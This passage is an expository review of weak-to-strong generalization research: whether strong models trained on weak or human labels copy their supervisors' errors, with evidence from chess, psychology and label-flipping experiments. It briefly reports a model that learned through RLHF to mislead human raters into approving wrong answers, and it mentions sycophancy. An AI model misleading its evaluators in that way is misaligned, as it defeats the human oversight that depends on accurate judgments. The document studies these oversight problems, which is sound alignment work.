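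On photographs in 100 categories, the student's agreement with its teacher stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. With few labels, the student was more accurate than its teacher. More labels brought its answers closer to the teacher's and removed most of that advantage.

Stanton and colleagues then investigated what kept the student from matching the teacher. With a smaller network, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images only from about 79% to 83%. Agreement reached nearly 100% when they started the student with weights that were 37.5% the teacher's and 62.5% random, but not when the teacher's share was 25% or less. They concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation, because the student could represent the teacher's predictions but training did not find the weights that produced them.

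This makes it plausible that a large language model would have trouble copying a small one even with ample capacity and data. The analogy is loose, though, because the students in the photograph experiments started from random weights, or close to them, while a pretrained language model already represents much of what it needs.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives more weight to the amount of data. It studies how the number of weak labels affects a linear student that can represent the same functions as its teacher and trains until it converges, so neither extra capacity nor early stopping can explain the results. In a second model, with a larger student, it finds that both the number of labels and the student's size matter.

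Stanton and colleagues also used a control that would suit weak-to-strong experiments. They trained a second student on a different teacher's predictions and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did, so most of the agreement was not specific to the teacher. A weak-to-strong version would train the second student on labels from a different but equally accurate supervisor. If it repeated the first supervisor's errors as often as that supervisor's own student did, the shared errors would be poor evidence of imitation.

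### Unable to imitate, or unwilling?

Error agreement can't distinguish a student that can't predict its supervisor's errors from one that can predict them but still answers correctly, because both give the same answers. But if the errors became easier to predict, as human errors may be, the first student might start copying them, while the second might not.

A more direct test would be to train the student to predict which items the supervisor gets wrong. The experimenters have the ground truth, so they could easily make the training labels. A student that did well on this task but repeated few of the supervisor's errors after naive finetuning would be able to imitate those errors but would tend towards correct answers.

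Burns and colleagues have some indirect evidence that students internally represent some correct answers that they do not output. They finetuned students on weak labels, then trained a linear classifier on the students' internal activations, using ground-truth labels. The classifier was right on 78% of items on average, noticeably more than the finetuned students. The same kind of classifier reached only 72% on the models before finetuning, so its access to ground truth does not fully explain the improvement.

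Making the task more salient also helped. Before training reward models on weak labels, Burns and colleagues finetuned them to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing them which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The more natural explanation is that the finetuning gave the student a better alternative to copying the supervisor's errors, since it did nothing obvious to make those errors harder to learn. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models and may have leaked useful information.

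In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that, in a simplified nonlinear model, a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher while drawing on its pretraining for harder features that the teacher cannot capture.

### Open models and similar mistakes

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The basic effect is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

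The confidence loss did better than naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the 2023 result, since EleutherAI estimated that its two models were in a size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect.

EleutherAI also trained a fresh copy of the student on the first trained student's answers instead of the weak labels. A copy that reproduced those answers perfectly would still be as accurate as the first student, so this should limit the damage from imitation. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. Removing the 10% of labels that most contradicted a simple classifier built on the student's activations gave worse results than ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all the task-relevant knowledge in these models.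 If so, there was little harmful imitation left to prevent. But the replication measured PGR, not how often students repeated their supervisors' errors.

Goel and colleagues asked whether one could predict a student's improvement from how similar its mistakes were to the supervisor's before training. Their similarity score is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of the score uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with more than two options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

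Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes were less like the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so much of the relationship came from students that started far behind and had more to learn. The untrained students averaged 75.1% accuracy, below the 79.2% of the finetuned "weak" supervisors.

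Unlike the misfit result, which measures disagreement after training, this score is available before training. It suggests weak labels are less useful when both models already make the same mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that they could not make models less similar without also changing their capabilities.

### Do today's models make the same mistakes?

If models increasingly make the same mistakes, a strong student may already share its small supervisor's errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set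 of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance.

Those chance rates assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option fools nearly everyone, two models can both choose it even if they have nothing special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen. The correction matters for explaining why models are alike, but it matters less for supervision, because an error shared by supervisor and student is harmful whatever its cause.

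Recent measurements still show that models' errors overlap a lot. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the errors of 15 frontier models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.38 on difficult questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All 15 were wrong together on about 3% of the questions, far more than expected from the pairwise correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of this may arise because unpredictable events cause all forecasters to err at once.

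Small models share errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities and found that different models' errors had correlations of about 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the dataset. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

Weak-to-strong experiments, however, pair a small model with a large one, and the errors of two such models can overlap much less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. On the RewardBench dataset, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between frontier models and small open models.

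The frontier judges in the study averaged 89% accuracy and the small judges 66%. At those accuracies, a correlation of 0.07 means that a frontier judge would be wrong on about 14% of the items a small judge got wrong, compared with 11% of all items. Because the small judge makes so many more errors, the correlation would have been only about 0.49 even if all the frontier judge's errors had fallen on items the small judge got wrong. The observed correlation is still small compared with that maximum.

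The answer may depend on how much more accurate the strong model is at the task. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges were right 68% of the time and the small ones 65%. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report for each group imply a correlation of about 0.16 between frontier and small judges on this dataset, roughly twice that on the first. A model much larger than its supervisor may not be much better at the judgments it has to learn.

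These studies measure which mistakes models make in their own answers, not how well they can predict another model's mistakes. A maths teacher can predict that a pupil will add the denominators of two fractions without making that mistake herself. Similarly, a large model's errors could correlate only weakly with a small model's, and the large model could still learn the small model's errors quickly from weak labels. Developers now use language models to write and label training data, so newer students may have seen far more output from small models than the GPT-4 students had. Correlations between models' own answers can't show whether this has made small models' errors easier to imitate.

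## Are human errors systematic, and can models predict them?

Even if strong students can learn small models' errors, experiments with small models will make human supervision look too promising if human errors are easier to learn. The premise that human errors are systematic and easy to predict combines three claims:

1. Different people make the same errors.
2. The errors depend on the item, so anyone who sees the item can predict them.
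3. A model trained on human text predicts these errors more easily than it predicts a small model's errors.

Any of these can be true without the others. If all the raters use the same misprinted answer key, they will make the same errors, but nothing in the items will show which answers are wrong. A rater who always prefers the longer response makes predictable errors that other raters may not share.

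How much it matters that people share errors depends on how developers collect labels. If five raters label every item, a majority vote will remove many of their mistakes when they err independently, but none when all five make the same mistakes. If a developer uses only one rater, a mistake peculiar to that rater does as much harm as one that everyone makes.

### Four kinds of rater

Suppose many of the raters who check an assistant's answers to general-knowledge questions believe that people use only 10% of their brains. This misconception fits the premise well because it is common, a model can tell from the question when it will matter, and it appears often in pretraining text. But much of that text says the belief is false, so the student probably starts out representing the correct answer as well as the error, even though the raters' labels would reward the error. A misconception that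 almost nobody has corrected in writing would be more dangerous, because the student would be less likely to represent the correct answer.

A tired rater might press the wrong button or skip a paragraph. These mistakes depend more on the time of day than on the item, and two tired raters may not make the same ones. A student model trained only on items and labels could average them out as random noise. But tiredness could also cause systematic errors if raters stopped reading closely and judged responses by their length or formatting.

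A fluent but wrong argument pushes all its readers towards the same wrong verdict, and the student can read it too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. The model must have learned to give answers with features that win approval from many raters whether or not the answer is correct, so some of the raters' errors were both shared and predictable from the answer.

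Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can still lead to systematic errors even with methods designed to help people check more capable models.

The fourth rater has to choose between two options that nobody can understand, such as two research plans written by a superhuman system. If the rater is effectively guessing at random, the errors are neither shared nor predictable, and the student would learn nothing from the labels, not even a wrong rule. Developers who knew that raters were guessing would probably stop collecting such labels and instead instruct the model to do what people want. The greater danger is that raters think they understand. They might then choose the plan that sounds more confident, and their errors would resemble those of the persuaded rater.

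Human errors range from nearly random to highly systematic, and the mix depends on the task. Errors caused by misconceptions or persuasive arguments support the premise that human errors are systematic, while those caused by tiredness or honest guessing mostly count against it.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess provides some of the best evidence on whether human errors depend on the item. Websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games, and ratings measure each player's skill. Engines, programs that play far better than any person, can evaluate every move.

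*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict human chess moves rather than find the best ones. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a narrow band of skill. The best network correctly predicted over 52% of human moves, although a position has more than 30 legal moves on average.

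Weakening Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, did not make it play like a weak person. Versions that looked only a few moves ahead matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and the strongest version tested was the best predictor of players at almost every level. Maia networks were most accurate on players close to the level they had learned from, so they must have captured habits that players at a given level share.

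*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3, the newest version, on 884,049 positions. It matched 57.1% of players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and Maia-2 isn't quite fair, because only GPT-3.5 had access to the earlier moves of each game. Still, GPT-3.5 did about as well as Maia-2 without being designed to predict chess players.

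Predicting human errors in chess is harder than predicting human moves overall, because many human moves are good and good moves are easier to predict. Maia was less accurate on worse moves, though it still predicted blunders better than Leela, the engine whose design it adapts. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that its model's advantage over the original Maia was larger on errors and blunders than on the best moves.

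Some of these errors follow known human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether Maia shared several biases that chess researchers had documented in people. Like people, Maia favoured captures and checks over quieter moves, and it was less likely than Leela to move pieces on the edges of the board. It did not share people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning one that lowers their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The network was right 67.7% of the time given only the position, and 71.7% when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Blunders therefore depend partly on the position, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

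A model that reproduces human blunders may still have the information it needs to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied over a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blundered when set to imitate weak players but found the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activations with an average accuracy of about 96%. Accuracy was almost the same at both skill settings.

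Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move, which raised the network's accuracy at the lowest skill setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. This is encouraging for recovering the truth from a model that has learned to imitate people. But the retraining used the correct moves, and the researchers had chosen positions in which the model could already find those moves at another skill setting. Developers supervising a superhuman model would not have the correct answers to train on and could not select cases this way.

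### Players short of time

Chess also offers a test of rushed raters, who are similar to tired ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded moves by players with under 30 seconds left because those players might be moving at random. Monroe and colleagues excluded all moves made after either player first fell below 30 seconds, describing these moves as noisier.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves. They trained two networks of nearly the same size on the same games, but gave only one of them information about the clock. Players made much worse moves when they had less than 5% of their starting time left, with the average loss per move, as scored by an engine, rising from 0.60 to 1.36 pawns.

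The network with the clock matched 59% of moves by players short on time, compared with 55% for players with plenty of time. This suggests that hurried errors aren't mostly noise, although moves late in a game may be easier to predict for other reasons.

The clock mattered most for predicting how often players would blunder. In 183,426 positions where players were short of time, people blundered on 11.6% of the most time-pressured moves. The network that received clock times blundered on 11.4%, and the network without them on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the first network's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%.

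Most sets of training labels do not record how rushed or tired the rater was. A student trained on them would learn an average of the rater's better and worse work, much as the network without the clock played worse than relaxed players and better than rushed ones. Recording the time spent on each label might help a student give less weight to hurried labels, but it would also make hurried errors easier to imitate.

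### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

The worry about weak-to-strong experiments concerns models that learn from human text, whereas chess networks learn from chess games. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by finetuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

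Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The researchers scored each model by its average *negative log-likelihood*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choice the person made. The table shows these scores as typical probabilities (geometric means).

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the person's actual choice |
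|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before finetuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Llama's score may matter more for the premise than Centaur's, because Llama predicted human choices almost as well as models that psychologists had built for these tasks, with no finetuning on behaviour. Human choices therefore seem salient to language models before they see any labels.

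Centaur was trained in a single pass over people's responses, which also resembles naive finetuning on human labels. However, it was trained on far more responses than there are labels in a typical weak-to-strong experiment, and many of the tasks measured preferences or learning, where a choice is not necessarily right or wrong.

Centaur's prompt also included each participant's earlier choices in the session. Centaur can still outperform the specialised models on some tasks when the prompt leaves out the instructions or other crucial information, so part of its success must come from patterns in the sequence of choices. A student model in a weak-to-strong experiment usually receives each item separately, so it could not use such patterns.

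Evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. Centaur predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training included no logic experiments. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task, also absent from its training, in which people must work out a rule and notice when it changes. The paper reports that a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did, and that Centaur kept using old rules much more often than people did.

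The largest recent measurement uses Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. In the Qwen family, base models predicted people's responses better with each generation. The further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison, and the decline was larger in newer generations.

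The effects were small, about 0.1 standard deviations on average, and were largest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct reasoning overwrites them.

So a student that starts from a base model may be more likely to imitate human errors than one that starts from a finished assistant. But the difference might disappear after finetuning on human labels. Centaur, which was finetuned this way, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better on the new tasks in Psych-201.

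### Shared errors and personal habits

Models can also learn patterns specific to one person. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. They finetuned BERT, an early language model, with and without a code that identified each example's writer.

The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on a set of science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain could be due to chance. The models could often identify prolific writers from the text alone, so they might pick up a writer's habits even without the code.

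Geva and colleagues then tested models on questions by writers who were absent from the training data. On the science questions, accuracy fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. To check whether the new questions were just harder, the researchers moved some of the most prolific writers' examples into the training set. This raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on the science and commonsense questions, which suggests that the models had done worse because they hadn't been trained on those writers' habits. It made little difference on the sentence test, which had many more writers and examples.

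The people in this experiment wrote the items, so it does not measure labelling errors. It shows that a model can learn a person's habits along with the task. It also suggests that these habits differ between people, since patterns learned from some writers often failed on items written by others.

In chess, a player's personal habits add relatively little to what can be predicted from their level. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which finetuning Maia on a single player improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. This took at least 5,000 of the player's games, and with about 1,000 the original Maia was often better. A newer method can tailor its predictions to a player from about 20 games.

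Facts about a person seem to help models predict their behaviour less than examples of that behaviour do. Adding details such as age, education and nationality to the Psych-201 transcripts barely changed the predictions of any model that Binz and colleagues tested. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a person's responses in one experiment to predict their behaviour in another, and reports better predictions than Centaur's. A student that trains on thousands of labels from one rater has plenty of behaviour to learn from, even without other information about the rater.

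### Are people easier to predict than small models?

Evidence from chess and psychology shows that models can predict people, but supporting the premise also requires a comparison with small language models, whose errors might be just as easy to predict, or easier.

The closest result is from the 2025 Centaur study. In an earlier experiment, people tried to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player in four economic games. The artificial player's choices had the same overall statistics as the human's. Given the same task, Centaur correctly predicted the human player's moves 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time.

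This may be weaker support for the premise than it looks, because Centaur learned to respond as participants do, and the people in the original experiment also predicted humans better than they predicted the artificial player. Centaur may have scored low on the artificial player because it accurately imitated their difficulty. The artificial player was also not a small language model, and its choices were not labelling errors.

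A better test would have people and a small model label the same items, with equal error rates. Experimenters would train a copy of the same strong model to predict each supervisor's labels, and measure how many labels each copy needed to predict its supervisor's errors on new items. If the premise is right, the copy trained on human labels should need fewer. None of the chess or psychology studies made this comparison.

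Predicting human errors might not require a very large student. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finetuned models much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on human choices and tested them on new experiments. In a gambling task that measures how strongly people dislike losses, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had a negative log-likelihood of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.69 for guessing. If finetuned models of very different sizes predict people about equally well, human errors may already be nearly as learnable for today's students as they will be for future ones. The result is weaker evidence about salience, since the small models had a lot of human data to learn from.

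### Predicting an average is not predicting an item

A model can predict how often people err without predicting which items they will get wrong. Dziwniel and Lu's network blundered almost exactly as often as rushed players did, but it could have done so by blundering in different positions. Its moves matched the players' 59% of the time, which is better evidence about individual decisions, though that figure includes good moves as well as blunders.

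A student that can predict its supervisor's errors may still not copy them. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 100 of 1,000 items, and a student can detect these errors as well as Maia's companion network detected blunders from the position alone. If the student is right 67.7% of the time on both mislabeled and correctly labeled items, it will flag about 68 of the wrong labels and 291 of the right ones. Only 19% of the flagged items have wrong labels, so the correct label is still the better guess at what the supervisor chose. The student would copy an error only where it was much more certain that the supervisor had made one, such as on a well-known misconception.

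Averaging over people makes errors easier to predict. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took chess positions that many players had faced and trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test set. The researchers suggested that grouping decisions may reduce noise, though these positions also came mostly from the beginnings and ends of games. But this measure counts a position as a collective blunder even if 85% of players avoided the mistake, and a student that learned the most common response would avoid it too.

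Noise in individual judgments therefore weakens the premise, but collecting more labels can strengthen it again. Developers often combine several raters' verdicts to remove random mistakes. This makes the labels more accurate, but the errors that remain are mostly systematic ones that the raters share, and a student will probably find these easier to learn.

### Errors on questions people cannot judge

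Researchers have millions of examples of people choosing chess moves and choosing between gambles without help, but judging the work of a superhuman system is a different task. Chess is closer to it than most of the psychology experiments are, because the player often can't find the best move. Still, choosing a move differs from judging an argument for one, especially an argument that a model has learned to make convincing.

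Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why such errors are hard to handle in *debate*, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The theory behind debate is based on an imagined, very long procedure in which people answer a hard question by answering many small ones. Debate is a way to reach the same conclusion while asking people only a few of the small questions.

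If people answer a small question inconsistently, the procedure can repeat the question several times and use the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help when people consistently give the same wrong answer, so the procedure then has to use different questions to get to the conclusion.

Irving's proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. (Developers might have other ways to deal with errors they can locate.) One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when the answers to any such set are wrong.

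Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, he will replace it. If she has 101 arguments, each sufficient on its own and based on a different question, at least one will survive.

Bob can't list his choices for every possible question in a realistic debate. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy whether it would reject each answer that comes up. Testing the copy on randomly drawn questions would show whether it rejects too many answers.

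The proposal depends on which questions ε refers to. People might be right on 99% of the questions they normally face, but skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely in the other 1%. People would then be wrong on nearly every question they were asked, and their record on ordinary questions would be a very poor guide to these errors.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect when people review research by AI agents. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper also argues that the agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that people may be unable to evaluate some of their arguments. A reviewer's past errors on human research might therefore be a poor predictor of what the reviewer will miss in the agents' work.

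One objection in the discussion of Irving's post applies to any attempt to measure human error beyond human ability. Even a small ε may let Bob change too many of the answers that matter, because only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bears on any particular debate. In the example with 10,000 questions, if only 100 were relevant to Alice's claim, Bob could replace the answers to all of them.

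Experiments also can't easily establish ε for questions that have no trusted answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Another was to set ε by trial, raising it until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly. This would show how much protection is possible while the system still makes useful progress, but not how often people were wrong.

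## Experiments with artificial error patterns

Strong students may be able to imitate human errors easily, but this does harm only if they do so. Experimenters can test whether students imitate errors by starting from correct labels, making some of them wrong according to a rule, and training a student on the result. If two rules produce the same number of wrong labels but very different students, the difference must come from which labels are wrong, because everything else is the same.

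Burns and colleagues ran several experiments of this type, looking for cases in which today's models could easily imitate their supervisor.

### A supervisor the student can copy exactly

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a list of numbers, or features. They trained linear classifiers to predict from these features whether a proposed answer was correct. The weak supervisors could use only the first part of the list, while the students could use more. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight.

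The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on many more test items than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied errors. The copying was imperfect, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

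The theory of linear students predicts roughly this result. In the terms of *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student can represent all of the supervisor's error, so it filters nothing out. (The theorem concerns squared error, and these classifiers used a different loss.)

Burns and colleagues then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. If random errors leave 70% of the labels right and a student is right on 90% of items, the student will agree with 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of labels, which is less than the labels' own accuracy. Students that copy their supervisor's errors can agree with it much more often.

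In the third version, Burns and colleagues combined both types of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student with access to all the features removed the random noise but kept the supervisor's own errors, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

This combination can make PGR misleading. Suppose a supervisor labels 75% of items correctly, and random noise then flips 20% of its labels. The accuracy of the labels falls to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. If the student recovers the original 75% and the strong ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 0.5. Yet the student may have every systematic error its supervisor had, and its PGR would be 0 if measured against the supervisor without the noise.

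Human labels probably contain both types of error too. A student trained on one tired rater's labels could reach a respectable PGR just by averaging out slips. Comparing the student with a majority vote of many similar raters would help check for this, since the vote also removes most slips. If the student were no more accurate than the vote, there would be little evidence that it corrected any errors the raters share.

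The linear experiment may exaggerate how much a finetuned language model would copy its supervisor's errors, because a new linear classifier lacks a pretrained model's initial tendency towards the right answer.

### Why adding noise does not help

Adding random noise to small models' labels made them harder to imitate but didn't produce better students, which seems to conflict with the claim that easier imitation leads to worse students.

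The experiment with the 300-feature supervisor suggests an explanation. Suppose a small model mislabels every sarcastic review, and noise then flips 20% of all labels. About 80% of the labels on sarcastic reviews are still wrong. The student needs more examples to learn this pattern, but it eventually learns the same one. The noise also flips some correct labels, so it slows learning the task as well as copying the errors.

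Noise makes individual labels harder to predict, but the supervisor's systematic errors stay as easy to represent as before, so the result is only weak evidence against the claim. A better test would keep the number of errors the same but move them to items where the student can't predict them.

### Six sets of labels with equally many errors

Burns and colleagues tested artificial error patterns with finetuned language models. For each dataset, they flipped the correct labels of selected items to create five sets of labels with the same error rate as a small model.

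| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What would help a student predict the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the small model gets wrong | Knowing the small model's weaknesses |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompts | The items with the most characters | Length |
| Shortest prompts | The items with the fewest characters | Length |
| Strong model unsure | The items on which the strong ceiling model is least confident | The student's own uncertainty |
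| Strong model confidently right | The items the strong ceiling model is most confident about and gets right | The student's own certainty |

PGR varied widely between label sets, although all the sets were equally accurate. Burns and colleagues plotted it separately for each dataset and reported that naive finetuning worked better when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss could help even when errors were easy to imitate.

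They also tracked agreement between student and supervisor during training on three datasets. Students trained on a small model's labels often improved before they overfitted, as in the main experiments. Students overfitted much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the task from the correct labels without learning the errors.

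*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this order of events. It analyses a small neural network that learns from the labels of a linear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training it for too long can make it worse again.

The speed of overfitting is perhaps the most useful result here, because it separates how salient an error pattern is from whether students can learn it at all. Given enough training, students may learn both a small model's errors and errors on long prompts, but they learn the errors on long prompts sooner, presumably because length is easier for them to represent. If human errors are also easy for a student to represent, developers may have to stop training much earlier to keep the student from learning them, and they will have no ground truth for deciding when to stop.

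However, the label sets differ both in how easy their errors are to imitate and in how much imitating them lowers the student's accuracy. Suppose each set contains 300 wrong labels, and a student trained on ground truth would get 60% of the 300 "unsure" items right. Copying all 300 errors would then lose the student 180 correct answers, compared with nearly 300 on the "confidently right" items. PGR could therefore differ between these two sets even if the student copied equally many errors in both.

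The length rules also produce an odd type of mistake. A student that copies the errors on long prompts has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite. A developer who noticed the rule could recover every correct label by reversing the labels on long prompts. People who struggle with long texts rarely make mistakes this way. They are more likely to skim, guess, or trust the opening paragraph, and they will often be right.

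### Giving the student its supervisor's answer

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak supervisor's label. The student only had to repeat that word to imitate its supervisor.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
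|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With naive finetuning, the students were almost exactly as accurate as their supervisors. They had the same pretraining and the same weak labels as before, and the questions were no harder. This is good evidence that a student with useful knowledge of a task can fail to use that knowledge when imitating its supervisor is easy enough.

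The confidence loss was nearly as ineffective on average, though it gave worthwhile gains on several tasks. This may be because the loss has little weight early in training. If a student learns to copy the supervisor's answer before the weight rises, the loss will reinforce the copied answers. On this explanation, the loss helps only when the student learns the truth before it learns to copy. Burns and colleagues didn't test this directly, but one could do so by using the full weight from the start, or by adding the supervisor's answer to the prompt only later in training.

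In this experiment, the student could read the supervisor's answer off the prompt in both training and testing, and one simple rule worked for every item. A future model might be very good at predicting what a rater would conclude, but it would still have to make that prediction from the item. The result is therefore closer to a worst case for these tasks, and we can't conclude that a model with accurate but imperfect predictions of its supervisor would also recover nothing.

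The added sentence also looks like an opinion from the user. Chat assistants tend to agree with users' stated views, a habit known as *sycophancy*. The students in this experiment were base models without assistant training, but the ordinary text that base models learn from often shows people agreeing with each other's opinions. Some of the copying may therefore come from this pattern as well as from the training labels. Replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with two meaningless symbols would help separate these causes.

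### Errors on hard items

People who supervise a stronger model will probably make most of their mistakes on the hardest items. Burns and colleagues called this a natural type of systematic error. They studied a milder version of the problem by training student models only on easy items with correct labels, then testing them on harder ones.

Chess puzzles are convenient for this because the website Lichess rates their difficulty. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when someone fails to solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, and counted those rated above 2000 as hard.

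Even models trained only on puzzles rated up to 800 did well on the full test set and outperformed the same models without finetuning. Many also improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any in their training data, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. But on the hard puzzles, training on easy ones didn't help and sometimes made the models slightly worse.

None of these models had seen a wrong label, so they can't have been copying mistakes. A student whose human supervisor is reliable only on easy items may therefore do poorly on hard ones even if it imitates no errors. If the supervisor also mislabelled hard items, the student might do even worse. A student that fails on the same hard items as its supervisor has therefore not necessarily learned to imitate the supervisor.

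On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the maximum difficulty of the items. Including harder items generally made students more accurate, though large students trained only on easy items often performed well. Small students got worse when the items became too difficult for them.

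A model and a person can find different questions hard. Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, as a rough substitute for human judgment. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings and with small models' confidence on mathematics problems, but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, but the extra context may have made them easier for small models. If people also find longer questions harder, a small model and a person could both fail on "hard items" and still make quite different errors.

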